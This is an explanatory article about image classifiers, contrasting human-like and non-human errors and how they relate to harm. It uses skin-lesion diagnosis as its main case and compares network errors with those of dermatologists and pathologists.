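# Human-like and non-human errors in image classifiers, and why the difference matters for safety

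## How an image classifier makes a mistake

An image classifier is a program that sorts pictures into a fixed list of categories, or classes, such as dog breeds, types of skin lesion or road signs. Classifiers help to read medical scans and steer driverless cars, so their errors can hurt people. A classifier that mistakes a husky for a malamute has made a human-like error, which is a wrong prediction that people would plausibly make when shown the same image. Mistaking an obvious dog for a cat is a non-human error, because people would not plausibly make it. Some researchers argue that non-human errors are more dangerous because people don't expect them and so don't guard against them. The usual score for a classifier doesn't help in judging that argument, because it counts all errors equally.

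### From pixels to a prediction

A picture reaches the classifier as a grid of numbers. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026), in *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, resize every medical image to 224 by 224 pixels, which at three color values per pixel makes 150,528 numbers. A neural network puts these through many layers of arithmetic and ends with one score per class. A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_k$ is the score for class $k$, its probability is

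$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

so that every probability is positive and together they add up to one. The program then reports the class with the largest.

An image classifier might sort photographs of skin lesions into four classes. Two are harmless: nevus, an ordinary mole, and benign keratosis, a rough patch or growth. The other two, melanoma and basal cell carcinoma, are cancers. For one photograph, the program converts scores of 2.0, 1.6, 0.5 and −0.5, in that order, into probabilities of 0.51, 0.34, 0.11 and 0.04, and reports a nevus. It reports only the most probable class, and the omitted probabilities can matter a good deal. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.05, 0.30 and 0.25, it would still report a nevus, although the combined probability of the two cancers would be 0.55.

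A prediction counts as wrong when it differs from the true label, which is the class that the makers of a dataset recorded for the image, such as a doctor's diagnosis. People assign these labels and can make mistakes. *Risk-Aware Robust Learning* (Pereira and Cordeiro, 2026) traces wrong labels in medical datasets to disagreement between observers and to inherently ambiguous cases. A label can also be correct but too narrow. *Not all Failure Modes are Created Equal* (Olmo, Sengupta and Kambhampati, 2020) describes a picture labeled "television" that shows a person inside a television. One classifier answered "boy" and another "snake", and both answers counted as wrong because neither matched the label.

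A network's output for an image depends on its weights, adjustable numbers that can run into the hundreds of millions. To set them, a training program feeds in labeled images, computes a loss (a number that is high when the network's probabilities fit the true label badly) and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this many thousands of times. Developers then test the network on images kept out of training. No one at any point in this process writes down what a melanoma looks like, or which wrong answers a dermatologist would find understandable. The standard loss, cross-entropy, depends only on the probability given to the true class.

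### Counting the errors

A confusion matrix is a table that shows which classes a classifier identified correctly and which it confused with each other. Each row is a true class, each column is a predicted class, and each cell holds a number of images. The example below uses invented figures for a classifier A tested on 100 images, 25 of each lesion type.

| True type (A) | Predicted nevus | Predicted benign keratosis | Predicted melanoma | Predicted basal cell carcinoma |
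|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 20 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Benign keratosis | 4 | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 1 | 0 | 20 | 4 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |

The correct predictions lie on the diagonal. They add up to 80, so the accuracy, the share of images that the classifier gets exactly right, is 80%.

The four types also fall into two superclasses, benign and malignant. A superclass is a group of classes that belong together for some purpose, in this case treatment, since malignant lesions need to be removed and most benign ones don't. Sixteen of A's twenty errors stay inside a superclass, such as the four moles that it predicted to be benign keratoses. A's superclass accuracy, the share of its predictions that fall in the right superclass, is therefore 96%. The other four errors confuse benign and malignant lesions. Three are false alarms, benign lesions that A predicted to be cancers,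 and one is a missed cancer, a melanoma that A predicted to be a mole.

Now a classifier B, on the same images:

| True type (B) | Predicted nevus | Predicted benign keratosis | Predicted melanoma | Predicted basal cell carcinoma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nevus | 21 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Benign keratosis | 1 | 21 | 2 | 1 |
| Melanoma | 5 | 2 | 17 | 1 |
| Basal cell carcinoma | 1 | 2 | 1 | 21 |

B is also right 80 times in 100, so accuracy alone gives no reason to choose between A and B. But only four of B's 20 errors stay inside a superclass. The other 16 are six false alarms and ten missed cancers, so its superclass accuracy is 84%. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call the share of malignant lesions that a classifier misses the critical error rate. Of the fifty malignant lesions, A misses one and B misses ten, so their critical error rates are 2% and 20%.

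Superclass accuracy has a blind spot of its own, because it lumps false alarms and missed cancers together. In a collection where nine lesions in ten are benign, a program that answered "benign" every time would reach 90% and miss every cancer. The two directions also differ in what they cost. A false alarm brings worry, expense and a second look, while a missed cancer goes untreated. (Medicine is not a template for everything here. Baeza-Yates (2026), in *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us*, a set of lecture slides, names conditional parole as a case where the false positive may be the worse error.)

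Real classifiers can be more like B than like A. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) trained ResNet-50, a common type of network, on ISIC 2018, a public collection of magnified skin photographs. The collection has seven lesion types, which they group as four benign and three malignant. The network classified 1,198 of 1,512 test images correctly, an accuracy of 79.2%. Of its 314 errors, 94 stayed inside a superclass, 153 were false alarms and 67 were missed cancers. So 70% of the errors confused benign and malignant lesions, and superclass accuracy was 85.5%, only six points above plain accuracy.

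*Privileged Lesion-Context Relational Distillation for Mask-Free Skin Lesion Classification* (2026) shows a few of the photographs behind such counts. In one, a network classified a benign keratosis as melanoma, which is a false alarm. The same network classified a dermatofibroma, a harmless lump in the skin, as a nevus, an error that stays within the benign group. In another case, a network confused a melanoma with an actinic keratosis, a sun-damaged patch that the ISIC grouping above counts as malignant. Under that grouping, the error is a wrong diagnosis but not a missed cancer.

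A confusion matrix counts a classifier's errors but doesn't show whether people would make the same ones. If a model classifies five melanomas as moles, the matrix is the same whether those five would have fooled every dermatologist or none.

### Confident and hesitant errors

The matrix also leaves out the probabilities behind each answer. The classifier reports the class with the highest probability, and that probability is its confidence. The doctoral thesis *Human Reliance on Decision Support Systems in High-Risk Scenarios* (Estévez Almenzar, 2025) gives two errors by a network that had to pick one of 37 breeds of cat and dog. It classified a Chihuahua as an Abyssinian cat with 46.24% confidence, and a Bengal cat as a Chihuahua with 20.83%. An even spread over 37 breeds would put 2.7% on each, so neither answer was a pure guess. For the Bengal cat, though, the second most likely breed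 had a very similar probability, and a slightly different photograph might well have changed the answer.

A clinic could have its software refer every prediction with a confidence below 0.6 to a doctor. The doctor would then check a melanoma that the classifier reports as a nevus at 0.51, but not one it reports as a nevus at 0.97. Only the low-confidence error gives the clinic a reason to check before anyone knows the right answer. Some evidence that such scores are useful comes from face recognition. In *A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition*, Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo found that the similarity score of face-matching systems could help predict their errors, with scores near 0.5 marking the doubtful pairs.

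Confidence is an output of the softmax formula, which doesn't guarantee that predictions made at 0.9 are right nine times in ten. A classifier for which this does hold is called well calibrated. Confidence is also separate from the kind of error. Both of the pet errors confused a cat with a dog, but one was made at more than twice the confidence of the other. In *Risk-Calibrated Learning*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates report that label smoothing, a training method that discourages extreme probabilities, improved calibration on skin lesions but barely changed the critical error rate, which was 38.4% with smoothing and 39.1% without it.

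### Where the distinction comes from

People who build classifiers have long known that some errors are worse than others. Sorting errors by whether a person would find them understandable is a newer idea, at least under its current names. In 2020, Olmo and colleagues wrote of "explicable" and "egregious" misclassifications. They took the first word from research on robot planning, where a robot acts on its own model of the world and a plan is explicable when it fits an observer's expectations about that model. They applied the same idea to wrong answers. A person who knows that a classifier will sometimes fail still expects certain kinds of errors, and would not expect it to classify a dog as an airplane.

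Their examples came from ordinary test pictures, not ones made to fool the network. A standard network classified tulips and orchids as crabs and plates, and a girl as a dolphin. They thought such errors would make users lose trust in a system, and attributed them to the training loss, which penalizes all wrong answers equally. To make explicability computable, they equated it with semantic distance, which is how far apart the true and predicted classes are in meaning.

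The term "non-human error" goes back to *The Relevance of Non-Human Errors in Machine Learning*, a paper by Ricardo Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar from EBeM@IJCAI 2022, a workshop on AI evaluation held in Vienna that July. Estévez-Almenzar later based a chapter of her thesis on the paper, and it opens with an elevator whose sign reads "Works 99% of the time". She supposes that most people would take the stairs, but that more of them would get in if the sign said the elevator fails 1% of the time and stops when it does, because they could weigh the consequences of a failure. She argues that evaluations of AI models are mostly like the first sign, in that they report how often a model works but not what happens when it fails.

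Her definition compares a machine's answers with a person's answers to the same problem. Non-human errors are those that only the machine makes. She claims that errors resembling human ones are easier to understand and manage. She does not assume that people are free of error or better at every task.

The test that goes with the definition used the 37 breeds. A network called Big Transfer classified 3,312 pictures with 93% accuracy and made 241 errors. Eight of these, a little over 3%, counted as non-human errors because the network mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. Baeza-Yates reports the same figures in his slides as results of the 2022 paper. The count of eight is based on a rule that no person would confuse the two species, not on people's answers to the pictures. Estévez Almenzar treats it as a lower bound, since there might also be dog breeds that the network confused but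 no person would.

Eight errors are a very small sample, and the 3% figure does not hold for other classifiers. When Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates ran a ResNet-50 on 18,500 web pictures of the same 37 breeds, it made 4,280 errors, of which 1,843 (43%) mistook a cat for a dog or a dog for a cat. Both the network and the pictures differed from the earlier test, so the cause of the increase is unknown.

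The two 2026 papers by Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates applied the distinction to medicine, with benign and malignant as the superclasses instead of cat and dog. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* changes the training loss to penalize missed cancers more heavily, while *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction* leaves the trained network unchanged and tries to correct its suspect predictions afterwards. The correction paper keeps the terms "human-like" and "non-human", and the training paper uses "visual ambiguity" and "semantic incoherence". Both count an error as non-human, or semantically incoherent, if the predicted class and the true class belong to different superclasses. This rule is much less obviously right for skin lesions than for cats and dogs, and Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates grant that people may make some of the errors it labels non-human. They answer that the method still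 works because the errors it targets are the harmful ones.

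## What "human-like" and "non-human" can mean

Researchers can call an error human-like in four senses. The true and predicted classes may be close in meaning, or people may make the same mistake on the same picture. The model may also fail on the same pictures as people do, with the same wrong answers, or it may fail for the same reason, by relying on the same features. Mistaking a husky for a malamute can be human-like in all four senses. Plenty of errors are human-like in only some of these senses, so the number of non-human errors a classifier makes depends on the sense used to count them.

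### Close classes

Olmo and colleagues defined an explicable error by how close the predicted class is to the true one. This definition requires a closeness score for every pair of classes, and they compared three ways to produce these scores for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck.

WordNet gave them the numbers for free. It is a database that arranges nouns in a tree, with broad concepts near the root and narrow ones, such as Labrador retriever, at the tips. If the shortest path between two nouns has $d$ steps, their path similarity is

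$$s = \frac{1}{1+d}$$

so a word scores 1 against itself and less against anything else. To test an error for closeness, a researcher looks up $s$ for the true and predicted classes and compares it with a cutoff. Nobody has to look at the picture.

Olmo and colleagues also surveyed fifty workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. For each of the ten classes, workers saw a grid of 36 sample pictures of, say, dogs, and scored how reasonable it would be to misclassify a dog as each of the other nine classes, from 0 ("highly unreasonable") to 4 ("highly reasonable"). Each worker gave 90 scores in about ten minutes and was paid two dollars. Olmo and colleagues admitted only workers with a high reputation, and included two questions with trivial answers to catch scripts and random clicking. They then averaged the scores for each pair of classes.

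The third set of numbers came from labels for individual pictures, which Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) had collected from 2,571 people for *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*. Olmo and colleagues averaged these labels over all the pictures in each class. Trucks and automobiles were less alike by this method than by WordNet or the workers' scores. People apparently find it reasonable to confuse a truck with a car when asked about the two classes, but they make that mistake less often when looking at a picture of a truck.

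Closeness also depends on which other classes are on the list. Peterson and colleagues, whose ten classes include ships and trucks, suggest that a network that confuses a dog with a cat might generalize better than one that confuses it with a truck. Estévez Almenzar, who uses 37 breeds of cat and dog, treats the same confusion as her prime example of a non-human error. For a photograph of a dog, "cat" is about the closest wrong answer among the ten classes, but a cat breed is as far off as a wrong answer can be among the 37 breeds. Anyone who judges errors by relative closeness will therefore judge the same answer to the same photograph differently when the list of classes changes.

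Olmo and colleagues defend scoring classes instead of individual pictures as less costly, and argue that mistaking a dog for an airplane is unreasonable whatever the breed. That must be right for most pictures of dogs, but their own results include the "television" picture with a boy on the screen. The two nouns are far apart in WordNet, yet anyone who looks at the picture can see why a classifier would answer "boy". On a conference poster about the same work, they note that existing knowledge bases may miss what counts as explicable in a particular context.

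### Plausible errors

An error is plausible if enough people who look at the same picture give the same wrong answer. If $q(k \mid x)$ is the share of people who assign picture $x$ to class $k$, then a wrong prediction $\hat{y}$ is human-like when

$$q(\hat{y} \mid x) \ge t$$

for some threshold $t$, such as 10%. This is the sense closest to the plain definition of a human-like error.

Checking whether people make the same error on the same image can separate errors that look alike when judged only by how similar the classes are. Suppose a photograph of a cat is so blurred that 12 of 50 people take it for a dog. A network that answers "dog" has made a human-like error. If the network answers "cat" for a dog in plain view, and none of the 50 people do, the error is non-human, although it involves the same two classes. The test can also count errors between dissimilar classes as human-like.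 A distant bird against a bright sky may be only a dark shape with two wings, and many people might answer "airplane".

Peterson and colleagues supplied the data for such a test on all 10,000 test pictures of CIFAR-10. Their dataset, CIFAR-10H, contains 511,400 human answers, about 51 per picture. Each worker sorted 200 pictures by clicking one of ten labels around the image, and the researchers shuffled the label positions between workers. Every twentieth trial was an obvious picture, and the researchers dropped 14 people who got fewer than 75% of these right. They chose CIFAR-10 partly because its pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels. On sharp pictures of clearly different objects, people make so few errors that 50 answers would reveal very little.

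Even at that resolution, people mostly agree. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used CIFAR-10H to compute a score that rises as people's answers give less support to the official label, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1. As networks became more accurate during training, the pictures they still got wrong had higher scores on average. The remaining errors of a good network therefore tend to be on pictures that people also find doubtful, although the score alone doesn't show whether people and the network choose the same wrong class.

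Fifty answers are enough to find common confusions but not to rule out rare ones. If 2% of all people would make a certain mistake, the chance that none of 51 people makes it is $0.98^{51}$, or about 36%. A single wrong answer among 51 could also be a misclick. The threshold for calling an error human-like has to be above the rate of misclicks, but the data don't determine how far above, and raising it turns some human-like errors into non-human ones.

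### Same pictures, same wrong answers

Researchers can judge whether a single error is plausible. They can also compare a model's full set of errors with a person's by showing both the same pictures and recording which ones each gets wrong and what each answers instead.

Estévez Almenzar puts her definition of non-human errors in these terms, for a yes-or-no task. Let $S$ be the set of cases where the true answer is yes, $T$ the cases where the model answers yes and $E$ the cases where the person does, with a bar for everything outside a set. The errors that only the model makes are

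$$M = (T \cap \overline{E} \cap \overline{S}) \cup (\overline{T} \cap E \cap S)$$

The left-hand part contains the model's false positives that the person avoids, and the right-hand part contains the model's false negatives that the person avoids. When there are only two possible answers, a person and a model that are both wrong about an image must have given the same answer, but with ten classes their answers can differ. For example, if a person mistakes a blurred cat for a dog and the model mistakes it for a frog, both are wrong, but they have made different errors.

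A model can make only plausible errors and still not fail where people fail. Imagine 100 blurred cats, each of which one person in five would take for a dog. A typical person gets about 20 of them wrong. A network that also takes 20 of them for dogs has made 20 plausible errors by the 10% threshold. If its errors fall independently of that person's, though, only about four will be on the same pictures, which is no more than chance would give. (Scores for this kind of match therefore subtract the overlap expected from chance.)

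Face recognition is a real case in which models' errors partly match people's. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues asked people to judge whether the two photographs in each of 543 pairs showed the same person. Two face-recognition models had judged the same pairs. The models had wrongly matched 126 pairs of different people, and the human judges repeated only 4.8% of those errors. When the photographs did show the same person, people and models tended to miss the match on the same pairs. By the set definition, most of the models' false matches were non-human errors, while many of their missed matches were errors that people also made.

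### Same cues

A model can give the same wrong answer as a person for a different reason. Suppose most of the wolves in a model's training pictures stood in snow, and the model learned to answer "wolf" whenever the background is snowy. If it then labels a husky in snow as a "wolf", the error looks human-like, because the two animals are closely related and some people would make the same mistake. But those people would be judging by the animal's coat, ears and face, while the model is using the snow.

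To test whether a model and people use the same cues, a researcher can change one thing in the picture and see whose answer changes. For example, the researcher could paste the same husky onto a lawn. If the model switches to "husky" while the people who said "wolf" still say "wolf", they were using different cues. This is the most demanding of the four tests because someone has to guess which cue to change, and each edit tests only one cue.

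This test is also the most useful one for predicting the next error. A model that identifies wolves by the snow around them may well mistake a poodle in snow for a wolf, which no person would do. Nobody could have predicted that from its mistake about the husky alone, because that error was ordinary when judged by closeness and plausibility.

### Harm and confidence

None of the four senses involves severity, the harm an error does in use, which depends on what someone does with the classifier's answer. For example, some edible mushrooms have poisonous lookalikes, and a person might well confuse the two. If a classifier labels the poisonous mushroom edible, its user may die, whereas the reverse error only makes the user miss a meal. The mushrooms look equally alike either way, so the difference in harm has nothing to do with how human-like the error is.

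Human-likeness and harm can be combined in all four ways:

| | Little or no harm | Serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-like error** | A pet app takes a husky for a malamute. A train's camera system misses a half-hidden person far from the tracks. | A foraging app takes a poisonous mushroom for its edible lookalike. The camera system misses a half-hidden person on the tracks. |
| **Non-human error** | A photo album files an obvious dog under cats. The camera system misses a person in plain view far from the tracks. | The camera system misses a person in plain view on the tracks. |

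The railway examples are based on experiments in *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (Müller, 2025). Participants looked at sequences of ten images of people near railway tracks, with red highlights on everyone the AI had supposedly detected. Müller placed the highlights by hand to control which people the AI appeared to miss. In the plausible misses, the person was tiny, low in contrast, partly hidden or in an unusual posture, while in the implausible ones the person was in plain sight. Participants rated the system's performance from 0 to 100.

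A plausible miss lowered the system's rating by about 30 points, and an implausible one lowered it by about 12 more. But where the missed person stood had the strongest influence. In one experiment, the average rating was 84.9 when the system missed someone far away and clear of the tracks, and 44.8 when it missed someone on the tracks right in front of the train. Participants gave lower ratings when the missed person was in more danger, even though an instruction video had told them that the system's only task was to detect people and that it couldn't judge danger. This suggests that people asked to rate how bad an error is will readily let harm affect their answer.

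Müller adds that the experiments didn't fully separate the two factors. A tiny or hidden person is usually farther away, where the train may still have time to brake, so some of the 12 points may reflect danger. The same overlap probably exists outside the laboratory, which makes non-human errors easy to confuse with harmful ones.

Olmo and colleagues give an example of how an error can be baffling without being dangerous. A driverless car in Australia that mistakes a kangaroo for a boy will still stop, as it should, but it may not stop if it mistakes the kangaroo for a bottle. Few people would make either mistake, and only the second is likely to cause a crash. Olmo and colleagues conclude that penalties for inexplicable errors may not match the penalties that a particular task calls for.

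The kind of error is also separate from the classifier's confidence in it. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* (Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates) describes semantically incoherent errors as high-confidence mistakes, but its formal definition sets no minimum confidence. The Bengal cat that a network classified as a Chihuahua with 21% confidence meets the definition, while a husky classified as a malamute with 99% confidence would not.

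### The superclass rule

In their two 2026 papers, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates classify an error as non-human if the predicted and correct classes belong to different superclasses, and as human-like otherwise. This rule is a version of the closeness test with only two distances, same superclass and different superclass.

Once someone has drawn up the groups, any two researchers who apply the rule to the same predictions will get the same count. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates say that it "removes subjective ambiguity". They needed this because they were training a second program to recognize error types from labeled examples. The rule also requires no human judgments of individual errors. Their network made 4,280 errors on the pet photographs, so collecting 50 human answers for each would have taken 214,000 judgments.

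This definition ignores the image itself. It puts the errors on the blurred cat and the obvious dog in the same category, because both mistake one species for the other. The examples in the papers hide this problem by adding a word that the definition lacks. *Risk-Calibrated Learning* illustrates semantic incoherence with "a clearly Benign mole" that a network takes for a melanoma. Most readers will agree that a person would not make this mistake, but they agree because of "clearly", and the definition has no test for how clear a case is. It would treat the error the same way if half of all dermatologists would also take the mole for a melanoma.

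The rule also goes wrong inside a superclass. Saint Bernards and Chihuahuas are both among the 37 breeds, so the rule wrongly counts a network's confusion of the two as a human-like error. Estévez Almenzar allowed for cases like this when she called her count of cat and dog confusions a lower bound. But the count is a lower bound only if every error in it really is non-human, and with blurred pictures some may not be. Without human answers, nobody can tell whether the rule overcounts or undercounts non-human errors.

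Whether an error counts as human-like also depends partly on the judgment of whoever defines the groups. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates acknowledge that defining the error types takes domain expertise and has to be done again for each task. They group actinic keratosis with the malignant skin lesions, so confusing it with melanoma is a human-like error. If they had grouped it with the benign lesions, the same confusion would be non-human.

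They answer the objection that people make some of these errors too by saying that the method targets the harmful ones. This is a fair defense of the method, but it replaces the claim that the rule identifies non-human errors with the claim that it identifies harmful ones. Even as a measure of harm, the rule is coarse. For prostate tissue, they group three grades of cancer together, so mistaking the most severe grade for the least severe counts as human-like. They also concede that a rule based on outcomes doesn't fully capture how people and models differ in reaching a decision, for example when a model relies on texture and a person on shape. So the rule doesn't test whether people and models use the same cues either.

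"Superclass-crossing error" is a more accurate name than "non-human error" for what the rule counts. The two names are nearly interchangeable for sharp photographs of pets, because a cross-species error on such a photograph will nearly always be non-human. For classes that look alike, deciding whether an error is non-human requires comparing it with human answers.

### Which people set the standard

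Whether an error counts as human-like depends on whose answers the classifier is compared with. Most people couldn't reliably tell a husky from a malamute, but a husky breeder probably could. Confusing the two is the textbook example of a human-like error, but to the breeder it might be a mistake no competent human would make. A beginner and a mycologist would likewise disagree about which mushrooms are understandable to confuse.

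Tschirschwitz and Rodehorst (2026), in *KαLOS finds Consensus*, write that computer vision researchers have often treated labels as a single "gold standard" and overlooked the variation between the people who supply them. That variation was large in the face-matching experiment by Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues. Black participants were wrong on 4% of pairs of Black faces and 55% of pairs of white faces. White participants were wrong on 10% of pairs of white faces and 45% of pairs of Black faces. Asian participants didn't do best on Asian faces, so the advantage for faces of one's own group didn't hold for everyone. The models had error rates between 7% and 9% for all three groups of faces. Whether a model's mistake about two white faces counts as human-like could therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

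Participants agreed with each other moderately well on pairs that the models had judged correctly, with a score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On pairs that the models got wrong, where a standard is most needed, the score was −0.05, so there was no common human answer to compare the models with.

The way researchers combine people's answers also affects which mistakes count as human. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues counted a human error when the average of three people's responses was wrong. Under a simple majority of three, a mistake that one person in five makes would count as a human error only about 10% of the time. This method would catch the mistakes that most people make but miss many that are common but made by a minority. Collecting 50 separate answers per picture preserves both kinds.

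The time people spend on each picture also affects which errors count as non-human. Peterson and colleagues set no time limit but asked people to be as quick and accurate as they could, and the average worker finished 200 pictures in 15 minutes, or about four and a half seconds each. People who studied each picture for a minute would presumably make fewer mistakes, so more of a network's errors would count as non-human. Resolution has a similar effect. If people see a sharp original while the network receives a shrunken copy, some of the network's errors will seem less human-like than they would if people saw the same copy.

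The right people to compare a classifier with depend on the question. To find out whether users will notice its errors, researchers should test the people who will use it, with the pictures they will see and the time they will have. Müller's participants were laypeople, and Müller expects that railway experts might have put even more weight on danger. If the question is whether a classifier could stand in for a professional, it should be compared with professionals. For skin lesions that means dermatologists, because they might never make an error that most of the public would.

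## Whether confusing benign and malignant lesions is a non-human error

The standard medical example of a non-human error is a network mistaking a benign mole for a melanoma. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates call this mistake semantically incoherent, whereas they liken confusing two benign lesions to the ordinary disagreement between human readers. If they are right, doctors should often disagree about which benign lesion they are looking at, but hardly ever about whether a lesion is benign.

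### A "clearly" benign mole

The example depends on the word "clearly", but the definition includes no test for what counts as clear. Without that word, the example describes a network that mistakes a benign mole for a melanoma, which dermatologists also do regularly.

Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates's ISIC 2018 network confused benign and malignant lesions in 220 cases, but they didn't ask dermatologists how clear those lesions looked. In a caption, they also describe a picture of breast tissue as "an obvious Mucinous Carcinoma", though a network classified it as benign. Only pathologists' readings of that tissue could show whether the carcinoma is obvious.

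### How often dermatologists make the same mistake

For *Comparing artificial intelligence algorithms to 157 German dermatologists*, Brinker, Hekler and colleagues (2019) sent dermatologists at 12 university hospitals 100 photographs taken through a dermoscope, a lighted magnifier that a doctor holds against the skin. Eighty showed nevi (harmless moles) and twenty showed melanomas, but the participants didn't know the proportions. For each picture, they chose either to biopsy or treat the lesion or to reassure the patient. They caught 74.1% of the melanomas and cleared 60.0% of the moles, so an average participant would have sent home about five of the twenty patients with melanoma and ordered a biopsy or treatment for 32 of the 80 moles.

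More than half of the participants were still training as dermatologists, but experience made little difference. Those with over 12 years of practice caught 73.0% of the melanomas and cleared 62.8% of the nevi. The wording of the question matters more, because a doctor who thinks a mole is probably harmless may still order a biopsy to be safe. The 32 biopsies therefore can't be counted as 32 diagnoses of melanoma. The missed melanomas are harder to explain this way, since a doctor who reassures a patient has presumably judged the lesion benign.

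Maron, Utikal and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists' Accuracy*, had twelve board-certified dermatologists each classify 100 photographs, half of melanomas and half of nevi, as benign or malignant. The dermatologists recognized 59.4% of the melanomas and 70.6% of the nevi, so they were wrong on about a third of the pictures. These were difficult lesions, since a doctor had biopsied every one.

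A network judged the same pictures and got 18% wrong. In a little over 40% of those cases, the dermatologist with the same picture gave the same wrong answer. Dermatologists got 35% wrong overall, so the network's errors were only slightly concentrated on pictures that dermatologists find hard. The network was much less confident when it was wrong (35% on average) than when it was right (72%). The dermatologists were nearly as sure of their wrong answers (61%) as of their right ones (67%).

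In a much larger comparison, Tschandl, Codella and colleagues (2019, *Comparison of the accuracy of human readers versus machine-learning algorithms*) had 511 readers from 63 countries sort batches of 30 test images from the ISIC 2018 challenge into the seven lesion types. The 27 experts with more than ten years of experience averaged 18.8 correct out of 30, while the three best algorithms averaged 25.4. The gap was smaller on images from sources that the training set didn't include. These averages count all errors equally, so they don't show how many of the experts' 11 or so errors per batch confused benign and malignant lesions.

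Readers in all three experiments saw only pictures. In a clinic, a dermatologist also sees the patient and can ask whether a mole has changed. *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists' diagnosis of melanoma* (Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues, 2025) covers 792 lesions that dermatologists at eight German hospitals removed because they suspected melanoma or wanted to rule it out. A panel of eight expert pathologists then examined the tissue. In 168 cases, the dermatologist's main diagnosis was melanoma and the panel found none. In another 35, the dermatologist favored a different diagnosis and the panel found melanoma. About a quarter of the dermatologists' main diagnoses were therefore wrong about melanoma, and most of those errors were false alarms. Even when dermatologists were most confident, their diagnosis differed from the panel's 18% of the time.

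Doctors had flagged all 792 lesions as suspicious, so the error rate for ordinary moles must be far lower. But if a network copied these dermatologists exactly, the superclass rule would still count every confusion of a nevus with a melanoma as a non-human error.

### Disagreement under the microscope

A biopsy often settles whether a skin lesion is benign or malignant, but not always. When Joann Elmore, a physician, had a skin biopsy, three independent readings ranged from benign to invasive melanoma. Her experience led to the largest test of how well pathologists agree on skin biopsies of this kind. In *Pathologists' diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) had 187 pathologists in ten US states each read 48 slides from a pool of 240. The researchers sorted the 8,976 readings into five classes, from ordinary nevi to thick invasive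 melanomas, and compared them with the consensus of three experienced skin pathologists.

| Diagnosis by the three-member panel | Readings | Read as class I or II | Read as class III | Read as invasive melanoma (IV or V) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: ordinary or mildly abnormal nevus | 935 | 98% | 2% | 0.4% |
| II: such as a moderately abnormal nevus | 1,342 | 87% | 10% | 3% |
| III: such as a severely abnormal nevus or melanoma in situ | 2,247 | 54% | 40% | 6% |
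| IV: early invasive melanoma | 2,169 | 15% | 33% | 52% |
| V: thicker invasive melanoma | 2,283 | 7% | 7% | 86% |

The top row supports the intuition about clearly benign moles. Pathologists mistook a class I nevus for invasive melanoma in only four of 935 readings. But they put early invasive melanoma in one of the two lowest classes in 326 of 2,169 readings. Class III contains both abnormal nevi and melanomas in situ, which haven't grown below the top layer of the skin, so the boundary between benign and malignant falls within that class.

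Pathologists also disagreed with themselves. 118 of them read the same slides twice, at least eight months apart, without knowing that the slides were the same. Of 840 slides they first read as early invasive melanoma, they moved 57 to one of the two lowest classes on the second reading.

Elmore and colleagues deliberately included many difficult cases, and they gave each pathologist a single slide without extra stains or second opinions. For the usual mix of cases, they estimate that an expert panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses. But they expect the panel to move 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses to the two lowest classes.

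The eight pathologists recruited by Haggenmüller and colleagues had a median of 34 years of experience. All eight gave the same diagnosis for 424 of the 792 lesions (53.5%), and at least five agreed on 91%. They were unanimous on only 10 of the 73 melanomas in situ. Among invasive melanomas, the panel failed to reach a majority on a third of those up to a millimeter thick, but on only about 3% of the thicker ones.

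### Why the two look alike

Nevi (moles) and melanomas both grow from melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. A melanoma can start inside an existing nevus, so one photograph may show both. Nevi are usually symmetrical in color and structure, while melanomas are usually chaotic. But Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, note that melanomas don't always follow this pattern. An early melanoma may not yet have the features that identify a late one. *Molecular Biomarkers for Melanoma Screening, Diagnosis and Prognosis*, a review article, places most growths of these cells on a spectrum from benign to malignant, with the best agreement at the two ends.

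Doctors classify a lesion as benign or malignant by what it is likely to do to the patient, and its appearance is only partial evidence of that. Benign lesions include brown moles, red or purple angiomas (harmless clusters of blood vessels) and dermatofibromas with a white patch in the middle. The superclass rule counts mistaking a bright red angioma for a brown mole as a human-like error, and mistaking a thin melanoma for a mole it closely resembles as a non-human one. But people would more plausibly make the second mistake. An inflamed form of benign keratosis can also look so much like melanoma that doctors often biopsy it.

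Experts don't entirely agree on which lesions count as malignant, either. Tschandl and colleagues report that some specialists regard actinic keratosis as a precursor of cancer rather than a cancer.

### How a lesion gets its label

Whether a mole counts as clearly benign also depends on how anyone came to know that it was benign. The ISIC 2018 training photographs come from HAM10000, a collection of 10,015 pictures from a hospital department in Vienna and a skin cancer practice in Queensland. Tschandl and colleagues accepted four kinds of evidence for a label:

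- **Biopsy.** Pathologists had diagnosed the tissue behind 53.3% of the pictures.
- **Follow-up.** A nevus counted as benign if it hadn't changed over three visits or a year and a half.
- **Expert consensus.** Two dermatologists had to give the same unequivocal benign diagnosis independently.
- **Confocal microscopy.** Some benign keratoses on the face got their label from this method, which images living skin in nearly cellular detail.

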